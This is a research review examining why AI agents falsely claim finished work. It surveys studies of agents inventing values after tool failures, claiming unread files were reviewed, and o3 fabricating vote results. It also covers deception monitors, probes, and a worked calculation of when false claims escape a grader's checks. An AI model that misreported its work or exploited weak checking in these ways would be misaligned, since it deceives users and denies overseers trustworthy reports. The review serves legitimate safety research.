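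Calling a false report a reporting error can hide much of what the agent did, as the logs collected by Guo and colleagues show. In one case, an agent searched for a dose of the drug Xarelto, logged "Dose found: None", and then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. In others, agents that could not download a document wrote one themselves, saved it under the requested name and analysed it as if it were the original. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agent often knows it lacks the information, but a line reading "None" shows only what the search returned, not how the agent interpreted it. Still, writing a replacement document is very hard to describe as misreading a tool's reply.

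Defenders of neutral labels can accept all of this. Researchers can count false reports first and sort them later, just as a hospital records how many patients died before it has established every cause of death. This is sensible, but it means giving up the claim that there is nothing more to find. Smyth, Advani and Xu and their colleagues leave intent out of their definitions, but that doesn't show that there is none.

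### Whether "it only predicts text" settles the matter

People who hold this view often argue that a language model only predicts the next word, so what it writes can be explained without beliefs. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) call this a debunking argument in *Deflating Deflationism*. They say it works only if accepting the next-word explanation means rejecting the one based on mental states, and the next-word explanation is better.

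They doubt that the two explanations usually compete. A description of someone's nerve cells can explain why they opened an umbrella, and it may still be true that they believed it was raining. Predicting text can involve reasoning. To complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model could learn to draw the inference. Similarly, predicting an accurate report after a tool error could involve registering the error.

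Debunkers usually reply that their explanation is simpler, but simplicity decides between explanations only if they are otherwise equally good. "It predicted the next word" would explain any output, "The tests failed" as well as "All 42 tests pass", so it gives no idea which to expect. The hypothesis that the agent registered the failure is riskier and more useful because it makes specific predictions, for instance that the agent will try to repair the tool.

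A debunker might also argue that an agent can't really have registered a tool's failure if it tries to repair the tool and then reports success. Grzankowski and colleagues warn against drawing such inferences from uneven behaviour, because people also fail to use what they know. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know that Noah built the Ark. This example also supports a weaker form of the error view. Creatures with beliefs make plain mistakes, so the report in A or B could be a mistake even if agents have beliefs.

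Grzankowski and colleagues think it can be legitimate to attribute beliefs and desires to language models in an undemanding sense, for example as internal states with the right content and effects, but they urge more caution about consciousness. They concede that such an account of belief may be false or incomplete for humans, but reply that a state that fits it would still be a real, if simpler, kind of mental state. They also accept that some debunking explanations may succeed. For example, models train on many human descriptions of experience, which plausibly explains why they can describe experiences without having any.

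Defenders of the error view can base their best reply on that last concession. A model may have learned a habit of ending coding reports with a line about passing tests. This explanation is much more specific than "it predicts text", and it predicts that the agent should write the same line after an error as after a pass, and should write it more often when the session looks like other finished coding sessions. If both predictions hold, one can explain the report without supposing that the agent had any belief about the tests. The explanation suits C well but D much less well, because a habit of ending on passing tests doesn't explain why the agent first wrote that the tests could not run and that it would say they had passed.

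## Does the agent have the information that it did not act?

An agent that writes "All 42 tests pass" is lying only if it believes, as it writes, that the tests did not run or did not pass. It may instead end its coding reports with such a line out of habit, whatever it knows about the tests. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to find out whether the agent has the information that the tests did not run or did not pass when it writes its report.

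### When the tool announces its own failure

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked a model for exact values in fictional company systems, such as a bank account balance. The model could get these values only by calling a tool, and the researchers made sure that the tool never returned them. The model had to call the tool once and could call it again on the next two turns, but every call returned the same reply. A quarter of the replies had the status "error" and reported a server fault or a timeout. The rest had the status "ok" but contained no usable value, much like the reply in variant B.

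An answer counted as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning, or declined to give one for an invented reason, such as a nonexistent policy. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 688 questions within the tool's stated purpose, 86 for each kind of failure. The model's *system prompt*, the standing instructions a developer gives it, required it to base its answer on the value the tool returned.

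| Status | What the tool returned | Dishonest answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| error | A server fault | 0.0 |
| error | A timeout | 0.0 |
| ok | "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3 |
| ok | Nonsense in place of the value, such as "#Zx!!" | 23.3 |
| ok | Out-of-date information | 18.6 |
| ok | Data without the necessary field | 14.0 |
| ok | Nothing | 8.1 |
| ok | A reply that broke off before the value | 3.5 |

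The model gave no dishonest answers in the 172 trials with an announced error. With three other system prompts, it gave at most one dishonest answer in 86 trials for each kind of error. It reported the failures it was told about but went wrong when it had to work out for itself that something had failed. This favours the view that false reports are mistakes. On this evidence, an agent in variant A would admit the failure, and false reports would come mainly from variant B, where the agent may believe what it writes.

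However, the 45.3% includes answers telling a customer that their balance is "[REDACTED]". These count as dishonest, just as inventing a balance of $4,182.30 does, but they would fool far fewer people. The breakdown also covers only one model, from 2025. Another Gemini model classified the answers, and one person checked a sample of 30.

### Why other agents left tool errors out

Guo and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They gave 11 models 200 tasks in which something prevented the agent from doing what the user had asked. In the first type of task, the agent had to answer a question from an attached file, but every tool for reading the file returned an error. On average, 62.5% of answers mentioned neither the failure nor another source. The share ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2, and was 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger relative of the model that Sethi and colleagues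 tested.

Differences between models may explain some of this, but probably not the gap between the two Gemini models. Sethi and colleagues found that smaller models fabricate more often, so the larger Gemini model should have done better.

Pressure to finish may be another cause, but encouragement in the prompt seems to matter little. Guo and colleagues built their agents with smolagents, an open-source framework whose standard system prompt includes the line "Don't give up!" Sethi and colleagues also tried that prompt, and their model still gave no dishonest answers after an announced error. Xu and colleagues reused the tasks from the earlier study and ran them with and without the line. Gemma3-12B made false reports in 57.9% of runs either way, while Qwen3-8B made them in 80.9% of runs with the line and 73.6% without it.

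The required answer format matters much more. Many of the file-reading tasks told the agent to pick from several options or to reply only with structured data, which left little room to admit a failure. When Guo and colleagues removed these requirements, the share of answers that hid the failure fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for a DeepSeek model, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. Even without the requirements, each model hid the failure in about half of its answers or more.

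The scoring rules are fairly similar. Both studies count a confident, unqualified answer against the model and accept an answer with a clear warning. But Guo and colleagues also count it against the agent if it took an answer from another source without disclosing that. Their agents could search the web, look in Wikipedia and list the files in a folder. In the other study, the model had only one tool and the values were fictional, so it could not have found them elsewhere.

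This may be the most important difference. When the only tool fails, the agent has nothing to report except the failure. When one of several tools fails, the agent can find a substitute and still have something to report, and the failure becomes a detail about method that is easy to leave out. The error messages in the file-reading tasks may have made this more likely. One was about a missing Python package, which looks more like an obstacle to get around than a reason to stop. The agent may also have taken many more steps between the error and its report. These explanations are plausible but untested, because neither study varied the number of available sources or steps while keeping the model and the question the same.

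An announced error therefore doesn't guarantee an honest report, and an agent that leaves the error out may still have noticed it. In another set of tasks, Guo and colleagues made the requested file unreadable and put a readable file with a similar name in the same folder. On average, 53.6% of answers relied on the second file without saying so. Agents that turned to it after failing to open the first must have registered the failure in some way, because they responded to it. But they may have thought the second file was another copy of the first, in which case they had no sense of hiding anything.

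### Files that the agent never opened

In OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues gave twelve models working tools and five sets of files to review. The reviews included a security audit of 100 code files and a check of 240 mathematical proofs. Each model's context could hold all the files for any one review. Each model attempted each review 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

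In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. Although the prompt had asked the agents to explain how they decided what to cover, 80.4% of these incomplete reviews were misleading: 52.8% claimed to be complete and 27.5% did not mention the unopened files (figures are rounded). The misleading share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Most of these models are newer than those in the broken-tool studies.

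The results are weaker evidence of what the agents believed. As in variant C, the agent would have to notice something it had not done, here by comparing the list of files with everything it had read during the session. A teacher who marks 240 exam papers and misses one that has stuck to its neighbour will sincerely say that she marked them all, although the unmarked paper is on her desk.

Agents can also pass on a mistake made by another agent. Many coding agents hand parts of a job to *subagents*, further copies of a model that do the work and report back. Smyth and colleagues count a file as opened if either the main agent or a subagent read part of it, so a file can count as opened even if the main agent never read it. In a separate experiment with six models, they required subagents in 600 runs and forbade them in another 600. Requiring subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews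 from 342 to 195, but raised the share of those reviews that were misleading from 80.7% to 93.8%. That rise would be expected if main agents sometimes trusted subagents that had overstated their work. But such trust can't be the main cause of misleading reviews, because most incomplete reviews were misleading even when the agent worked alone.

Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read almost all of it. This is harder to explain as honest miscounting, because it is difficult to overlook nine tenths of a job by accident. If agents were losing track, false claims should be most common when they had read nearly everything. Indifference fits better, because the claim hardly depended on how much the agent had read. Lying could also fit if the agents noticed the gaps, but these figures don't show that they did.

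Agents disclosed the gap in about a fifth of the incomplete reviews, so they can sometimes detect it. But an agent that detects a gap in one run may not look for one in the next.

Smyth and colleagues also describe how an agent can misreport text that is directly in front of it. They gave a model a single file containing a faulty proof and asked for the usual approval. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step correctly, without noting the change. It also wrote that every step came with a justification, although the faulty step was the only one that didn't. The researchers suggest that the model recognized a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the text. If the same thing happens with tool replies, an agent could receive an error message and report 42 passes without being dishonest.

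Results from OpenAI suggest that models are especially bad at detecting that something is missing. OpenAI classified 87% of o3's responses as deceptive when it asked the model about charts but had removed the images, compared with 61% when browsing tools were broken and 47% in coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not overcome. For gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI had trained to admit when it could not complete such tasks, the rates were 9% with missing images and 17% in coding. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but o3's difficulty with missing images was evidently not a fixed limit of such models.

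### What agents write before they report

A chain of thought can show more directly what information a model had. Halstead and Westover gave o3-mini code that finds the prime factors of 6,340,427 by trying each possible divisor in turn. Following the code exactly would have taken well over a thousand divisions, and the model also had to state whether it had skipped any steps. A comment in the code implied that the number was prime, but it is 1,861 × 3,407.

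According to the summary of its reasoning, o3-mini tried some shortcuts, noticed that it had skipped steps and decided to tell the user that it had not. Halstead and Westover say they picked the example because the deception is so explicit in the summary. A summary may also leave out or distort parts of the reasoning.

In a more informative follow-up, they removed the misleading comment. o3-mini still nearly always called the number prime, but it claimed much less often to have done the full search. They think the comment had made the model more confident that a full search would give the same answer. If so, o3-mini resembled an agent that expects every test to pass and whose only false claim is that it ran them. But they also consider that the request may have been so absurd that the model took it as an invitation to lie.

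They then ran five versions of the prompt about 30 times each on two other models. Their table records 61 false assurances and 60 admissions from o1-preview, and 123 false assurances and 3 admissions from o1. The percentages in their text, 6.7% and 27%, do not match these counts. The false claim was common, but these counts don't show how often the models had noticed that their answers were false.

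OpenAI looked for deceptive reasoning on a much larger scale by running an automated monitor over the chains of thought from conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. When OpenAI tested the monitor on an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, 81% of those it flagged were deceptive (its precision), and it caught 84% of the deceptive ones (its recall).

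Precision depends on how common deception is. If half the conversations in the internal set were deceptive, these figures would mean the monitor wrongly flagged about 20% of the honest ones. Its error rate on honest responses must have been lower in real use, where it flagged less than 5% of all responses. So either deception was fairly rare in the internal set, or the honest conversations there were harder to judge than ordinary ones.

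Suppose that in real use the monitor catches 84% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Then about 4.6% of o3's responses were deceptive, and 80% of the flags on o3 were correct. For gpt-5-thinking, about 1.3% of responses were deceptive, and only 53% of the flags were correct. The monitor's flags would be much less reliable for the more honest model, and the published flag rates would understate the difference in deception between the two models.

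The recall figure has a different weakness, because people can label only the deception they recognize. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda point out that labels based on the chain of thought mark a deceptive response as honest if the deception isn't written there. If OpenAI's labels relied on the chain of thought, the monitor may miss far more than 16% of deceptive responses.

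Some of the flags concern missing citations rather than false reports of completed work. In these cases, gpt-5-thinking decided not to cite sources although its instructions required it to, often when it had no relevant sources to cite.

Chains of thought are still worth reading. In further tests that OpenAI added to the system card in April 2026, monitors with access to the chain of thought were substantially better at inferring properties of a model's behaviour than monitors with access only to its actions and final outputs. OpenAI also found that gpt-5-thinking was poor at following instructions about how to write its reasoning, which suggests that it could not easily keep a plan out of its chain of thought.

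A written plan like the one in D is therefore good evidence that the agent had the information. The absence of a plan in A and C is much weaker evidence that the agent lacked it. Smith and colleagues argue that current models struggle to carry out complicated deception without writing out their reasoning, but claiming that some tests passed takes only one sentence and may not require written reasoning.

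### A probe that predicts false reports

Xu and colleagues looked for signs of a false report inside the model. Their system, MCAIR, records a model's activations at each step, just before the model starts to write. It then joins three sets of numbers into one list, *z*: the activations from the first step, a weighted average from the last two or three steps before the final report, and the activations from just before the report. A probe turns this list into a probability that the report will falsely claim completion:

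*p* = σ(*w* · *z* + *b*).

Here *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant, both learned from labelled examples. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

The examples came from 3,210 runs by three small open models, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B. The task was impossible in 1,779 runs. The agent falsely reported completion in 940 of these and admitted failure in 839. In the other 1,431 runs, the task was possible and the agent completed it.

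On tasks that Xu and colleagues kept out of the training data, the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.79 and 0.80 for all three models. The best F1 scores from language models that read the agent's output were lower, between 0.70 and 0.77. The probe's AUC was between 0.91 and 0.93, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen false report higher than a randomly chosen faithful one more than nine times in ten.

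The probe uses activations from before the first word of the report, so the model's state is already distinctive in many of the runs that will end in a false report. That difference may not be information about the failure. All the false reports came from impossible tasks and most of the faithful ones from possible tasks, so a probe that recognized only whether a task was impossible would get an F1 score of about 0.69 and an AUC of about 0.82 on the full set of examples. The real probe did better, so it must also separate some of the false reports from the honest admissions. Its AUC for this harder distinction, calculated from the published figures, was at least about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

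Even this result may not reflect anything the agent had learned about its own actions. When Xu and colleagues removed the activations from the first step, the F1 score fell from 0.79 to 0.73 for Qwen3-14B and from about 0.8 to 0.69 for the other two models. At the first step, the agent has read its instructions but has done nothing yet, so it can't have registered that anything failed. The probe may be predicting false reports from the kind of task, since agents made them about twice as often on some kinds as on others.

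Even if a probe detected specifically that the tests had not run, it would not show whether the agent uses that information, which Herrmann and Levinstein require of a belief. Xu and colleagues used the probe's score to prompt agents to check their own work, but did not alter the activations.

### Beliefs that change with the context

Asking the agent afterwards whether it ran the tests may not settle the question, because a model's beliefs may depend on the conversation it is in. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. Gemini kept to this identity under ordinary questioning and gave it up only when they presented strong evidence or used prompts designed to break through its instructions. When some other prompts gave it a theatrical role, such as a Secret Service agent guarding a facility beneath the White House, telling it to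 stop roleplaying was nearly always enough to make it identify itself as Gemini.

They conclude that some prompts seem to change what the model believes, while others only get it to play a role. So a model may contradict itself across two conversations and still be honest in both.

In variant C, for example, a system prompt may have described the agent as a careful engineer that always tests its work, and the agent may have assumed it had run the tests. The same model could read the transcript in a new conversation and truthfully answer that the tests never ran.

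Actions are usually better evidence than answers. Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two helps to infer the third. If a dog wants food and steals it only when the kitchen is empty, we can guess what it believes about people. It is often unclear what language models want, if anything, so an action alone can fit several beliefs.

This weakens the evidence from the attempted repairs in the fuller version of variant A. If the agent was making the repairs to get the tests to run, they suggest that it believed the tests had failed. They are much weaker evidence of that belief if it was only producing the steps that usually follow such an error message.

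Agents are still easier to interpret than chatbots because an agent also acts, and its actions can contradict its words. Smith and colleagues suggest studying agents partly for this reason, but warn that realistic tasks introduce many more alternative explanations, as the conflicting results on tool errors illustrate.

### What a decisive experiment would vary

An extension of the replay test, in which the same agent gets different replies from the test tool, could help settle the question. Besides passes and failures, the tool could return a clearly marked error, the same error in the middle of a long reply, or a bare "ok". Researchers could run each condition with and without another way to get results, with a free or fixed answer format, and with the report due immediately or twenty steps later. If false reports become more common only with delay, the agent is probably losing track of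 the error. If they become more common as soon as the agent has another way to get results, forgetting is a poor explanation.

For variant C, researchers could instead take a session in which the tests passed and, just before the report, delete the tool call, its result and every later mention of them. An agent that still reports 42 passes is not basing its report on the record.

The experiment also needs a measure of belief that does not rely on the agent's word. Just before the report, the agent could have to choose between spending its last few minutes of computing time on the test suite and spending them on another useful job. An agent that believes the tests have passed has no reason to run them again. Making the choice might prompt it to check the record, so in half the runs the choice should come after the report. The three explanations would predict different results after a failed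 run:

| Explanation | What the agent reports | How it spends the time | What happens if the tool's error is made clearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The tests passed | On the other job | It admits the failure and runs the tests |
| Indifference | The tests passed | Unrelated to its report | The report stays the same |
| Lie | The tests passed | On the tests | It still reports that they passed |

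Some agents would fit two rows. An agent that takes the time to run the tests, but would have reported passes for the same reasons whatever the results, is both lying and bullshitting, like the umbrella seller Louise.

Finally, researchers could train a probe on honest sessions to detect whether the tests had run, then change the corresponding activations in a session where the tests had not run. If the agent then spent its time on the other job, the representation would be guiding its behaviour much as a belief does. If only the probe's reading changed, the probe would have found information about the failure, but the agent would not have been using it. Outside researchers could do this only with models whose internals are public, but the companies could do it with any of their own models.

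## Do false reports follow rewards and what the reader can check?

Even if an agent has the information that its tests never ran, we still need to explain why it writes "All 42 tests pass." If false reports are random errors, the agent should also sometimes report a failure when every test has passed. If training rewarded claims of success, nearly all its false reports should overstate the work, and they should be most common where nobody can check. Researchers can therefore use the direction of the errors to test functional deception against random error, but only if they count errors in both directions.

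### Counting errors in both directions

The test compares the rate at which an agent reports success after failing with the rate at which it reports failure after succeeding. Raw counts would be misleading because an agent that fails nine tasks in ten has nine times as many chances to overstate its work as to understate it.

Few studies measure the second rate. Yang and colleagues' classification of false claims has no category for understatement. They also started from claims that users had challenged, and a developer is unlikely to challenge an agent for understating a repair that works. Advani looked for false reports only among failed attempts, where an agent has no success to understate.

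Advani's totals for the everyday tasks in AppWorld still allow a rough count of errors in each direction. Two of the agent designs sometimes recorded "fail" when they finished. Among their runs that ended with a recorded status, 1,879 had failed and about 589 had succeeded. The agents recorded "success" after 1,425 of the failures (75.8%) and apparently never recorded "fail" after a success. This suggests that the errors all favored success, but the zero would not be evidence of that if the benchmark automatically scores any run that ends in "fail" as a failure. Advani doesn't say whether it does.

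Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, counted both overestimates and underestimates of success. They had agents attempt 100 difficult programming tasks and asked other agents to estimate the chance of success at various stages. For failed attempts, 62% of the estimates put the chance of success at 70% or more, while for successful attempts only 11% put it below 30%.

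These agents were also too optimistic when they judged patches (proposed code changes) by another company's model, which is hard to explain as an attempt to look good. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 percentage points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

Honest errors can be one-sided. The agents in this study succeeded at only 22 to 35% of the tasks, and an agent used to easier work might sincerely expect most attempts to succeed. One-sided errors are therefore evidence against random error, but they could still come from a sincere bias.

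An agent that always ends by marking the task as done would also produce one-sided errors, because it could never wrongly report failure. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, ran an agent on 361 desktop computer tasks. It failed 71 of them and claimed success in 64 of those failures. In about 9,100 calls, it never used its command for declaring failure. In one failed run it wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible," and then marked the task as done, which suggests that it had registered the problem. Kumar and colleagues report no evidence of strategic deception.

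### Where somebody else can check

Advani's study has the most striking evidence on the more revealing question of whether false reports depend on what others can check. It covers 9,876 customer-service attempts by models from eight families, as well as the 1,879 failed AppWorld runs by older models.

| Tasks | Attempts | Failures | Failures reported as successes | Failures honestly admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
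| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 1,879 | 76% | 24% |

The remaining customer-service failures ended in messages too ambiguous to classify. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent could change the company's records, so the simulated customer had to take its word for a refund. In the telecom tasks, the customer also controlled part of the system and could check whether a repair had worked. False claims of success were about fifteen times less common there, as one would expect if agents made them mainly when the customer couldn't check.

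Advani presents this as an observation, not a causal claim. Only one set of tasks gave the customer any control, and that set produced just 15 false successes and differed from the others in many ways. The low rate could also be because the agents knew more, rather than because they were more likely to be caught. A customer who can see that the phone still has no signal can tell the agent, which gives the agent better evidence that the repair failed.

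The AppWorld results are just as open to interpretation. Agents wrote "success" after 94.5% of failed Spotify tasks but only 65.2% of failed Amazon tasks. Advani suggests that failure is harder to hide when the task is to place an order or make a payment. It may also be harder for the agent to overlook, since a missing order is a clearer sign of failure than an incomplete search through playlists.

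False success was also most common on the easiest tasks, where it made up 88.2% of failures, compared with 70.1% on the hardest. If agents claimed success to avoid laborious work, we would expect it to be more common on harder tasks. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure, so many may have stopped early because they thought they had finished. That explanation is less convincing on the hardest tasks, where agents that falsely claimed success had made more calls than those that admitted failure (51 against 34).

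### How confident wording misleads AI judges

Training can reward false claims only if graders believe them. Advani tested whether language models could tell false successes from real ones, using five models as judges and five ways of asking. The best result was an AUC of 0.64, not much better than the 0.5 expected by chance. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the expected actions, did not help.

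Confident wording seems to be much of the reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges rated conversations containing phrases such as "has been processed" as 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than those containing admissions of failure, whatever the outcome. In a small experiment, Advani also had GPT-4o rewrite honest admissions as confident claims of success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. Two judges each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases, so confident wording can change a verdict by itself.

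These judges were not grading agents during training, but a training grader with the same weakness would reward an agent for reporting success after a failure. Yang and colleagues cite a similar case. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts what an agent's tools will return, learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. Its scores from an AI judge rose, but its predictions became no more accurate. Yang and colleagues also mention a test in which persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons, so confidence alone doesn't fool every grader.

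### Why training may favour claims of success

OpenAI lists rewards for tricking fallible graders among the causes of deception, and adds that models may learn such tricks even when their own reasoning shows uncertainty. Ryan Greenblatt gives a broader account in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), based mainly on long projects with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He describes *apparent-success-seeking*, in which a model tries to look as if it has done well, possibly at the expense of other aims. He blames this mainly on flawed rewards for tasks whose results are hard to check.

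Greenblatt found that the models tended to skip parts of a task that were difficult if it was also hard to tell whether they had been done. In one case, Claude ran a script to set up new machines, got error messages and reported that the job was done. When he asked about the machines later, it acknowledged that the script had failed. He also found that the models tended not to test their software as a whole, and guesses that failing tests were associated with low rewards in training. That would be one way for variant C to arise, since an agent won't see tests fail if it doesn't run them.

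The models' behaviour also seemed to depend on who was reading their work. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, the models often invented excuses, such as a deadline that didn't exist. They were much more responsive when a human user hinted that something needed doing. This is one person's experience, and Greenblatt says that his unusually hard, autonomous projects make the problem more common. He doesn't think the models were planning to deceive. He suspects a mixture of habits and motivated reasoning, and says he hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way.

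Training may also reward doing less work. In Fortune's *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, Nolan (2026) reports a case in which Claude Code said it had checked 80 files after opening 11. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, told her that human graders used to favour long answers because they looked thorough, and that developers then pushed models to be concise to save money. If developers push too hard, he says, models quietly do less than users asked. His account explains why an agent might skip files, but not why it would claim to have checked them. For rewards to explain the false claim as well, training must have rewarded it more than admitting that files were skipped.

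### A worked example of the incentive

A simple calculation shows when a false claim pays. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose the agent could not run the 42 tests. If it claims success and nobody checks, it earns 1. If somebody checks, which happens with probability *q*, it loses *c*. If it admits the failure, it earns *r*. On average, claiming success pays better when

(1 − *q*) − *qc* > *r*, or equivalently *q* < (1 − *r*) / (1 + *c*).

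With *c* = 1 and *r* = 0.3, the false claim has the higher expected reward as long as the chance of a check is below 0.35. Other values of *c* and *r* give very different thresholds.

| Loss if caught (*c*) | Reward for admitting failure (*r*) | A false claim pays when *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The last row describes a grader that gives 1 to apparent success and 0 to everything else. An honest admission of failure then scores the same as a lie the grader catches, so the agent loses nothing by claiming success and gains on average unless the grader catches every false claim. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives a condition of the same form for a system whose proposals an auditor sometimes checks, and also accounts for the resources needed to write an honest or a misleading report. In that system too, checking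 can discourage misreporting without catching every case.

Some response formats don't let a model admit failure. In *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), models falsely reported success in 85.0% of cases when they had to choose from fixed options after a visible tool failure, but almost never under neutral prompts. The two conditions used different tasks, so the format may not fully explain the difference.

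The agent doesn't have to do this calculation, because it can learn a habit of false reporting through reward. That habit depends on how often graders checked similar work during training, not on whether today's programmer will read the log. Only an agent that takes account of its current reader would make fewer false claims to a careful programmer than to a careless one.

### Models that act on what they think the grader rewards

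In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether models take account of their graders. They used checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training) from a capabilities-focused run of o3 that included no safety training. They made two copies of each checkpoint and trained each copy further on a different set of invented documents. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewarded completing the task at all costs, while the company's leadership demanded honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task completed.

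Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, even though it needed the tool to finish. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise, in roughly 300 trials per condition.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

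The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. It also grew in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified figures in a regulatory report. This test is closer to a false report of completed work. In a third set of tests, on harmless matters such as which quotation marks to use in code, later checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or the company. When the documents instead contrasted users' preferences with the company's, the results changed comparatively little over training.

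This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it believes its grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations, including that later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, and found none adequate. The results don't show how the released o3 behaves, since OpenAI trained it further. They also don't show that ordinary false reports come from thinking about graders, because the researchers put the beliefs about the grader into the model.

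*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar effect in models that were not retrained. Five models repeatedly explained which factors lay behind a decision, knowing that an auditor would check only part of what they reported. They left out and distorted more when the amount of checking depended on their report than when it did not. The effect was clearest in the two strongest models, over longer games in which they could learn from feedback. The models were explaining decisions, however, not reporting on work they had done.

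### Whether doing and reporting ever came apart in training

Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations for overclaiming but did not test either. The first is *specification gaming*, in which the model satisfies the signal that graders reward without doing what they wanted. On this explanation, graders couldn't tell finished work from a convincing claim, so training rewarded the claim. The second is *goal misgeneralization*, in which graders judged the work correctly, but the training tasks were easy enough that the agent always did the work it reported. Because running the tests and reporting that they passed always occurred together, a model could have learned only to report passing tests. This error would not show until the model met a test suite it could not run.

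Under Artiga and Paternotte's theory, a false report is functional deception if specification gaming produced it and an error if goal misgeneralization did.

Models often fail at hard tasks during training, so completing a task and reporting it complete probably did not always go together. But the misgeneralization reading requires only that training did nothing to make reports accurate after a failure. That would be true if graders ran the software themselves and gave every failed attempt zero, whatever its report said, because false claims and honest admissions would then have earned the same reward.

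*Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (2026) shows a version of this in a search program. A language model proposed solutions, and the program scored each one exactly and kept the best. The solutions improved, but the model's stated confidence stayed inflated, and the selection did not favour accurate reports. The program selected among proposals without retraining the model, so the result is only an analogy to training, but it suggests that rewarding good work does not by itself produce honest reports.

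The agents' optimism about other models' patches fits the misgeneralization reading best, because it looks like a general expectation that work succeeds. So does a result from *StressWeb* (2026). When researchers disturbed the web pages that agents were using, actual successes fell sharply, but claims of success stayed comparatively high, at up to 5.3 times the number of actual successes. An agent that had learned to expect success would behave this way when its surroundings changed.

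The o3 checkpoints' behaviour fits specification gaming better, because it changed with their beliefs about the grader. A model that couldn't tell doing a task from reporting it done would have no reason to make that change. The excuses that Greenblatt's agents gave to AI reviewers also suggest specification gaming. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, models almost never falsely claimed success under neutral prompts, which suggests that they can tell the difference, at least when the failure is obvious.

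Both explanations may be right, each for different tasks. AI companies could check by taking failed attempts from their training records and comparing the scores where the agent claimed success with the scores where it admitted failure. If the false claims scored higher, training rewarded them, and if the scores were equal, the claims have another cause.

### Why a bullshitter would produce the same pattern

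Specification gaming may produce a bullshitter who wants to impress instead of a deceiver in the functional sense. Such a speaker overstates because good news impresses people, but is most careful in front of anyone who might check, because a failed bluff impresses nobody. We should therefore expect one-sided errors that shrink under scrutiny from bullshit as well as from deception. In the *Machine Bullshit* experiments, training for approval made claims more favourable and less dependent on the facts.

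In AI Village, a long-running project, agents from several companies pursue open-ended goals with their own computers. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reviews falsehoods by these agents, many of them self-serving. When human users asked the agents to hold a vote on whether o3 should remain leader, o3 made up results in its own favour, although 9 of the 13 votes were against it. Several Claude models promoted a benefits eligibility tool after the charity Heifer International had turned it down. Their emails gradually turned the rejection into an endorsement, until Claude Opus 4.1 described the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally". Claude Opus 4.1's memory contained both the rejection and another agent's claim that the charity had validated the tool.

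After running 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each, the project had not found an agent that stated an intention to lie in its chain of thought and then lied. Tekofsky chose the examples partly because they are funny, so they don't show how common such falsehoods are. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave up and blamed software bugs for its own misplaced clicks, which understated what it could have done but also excused its failure.

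The Claude models also made up most of the email addresses, so only a few dozen of about 300 messages reached anyone. Making up addresses doesn't help to promote the tool, as a false endorsement might, because the emails never arrive. This looks more like a habit of filling gaps with whatever sounds plausible, which sometimes happens to be flattering, than a strategy.

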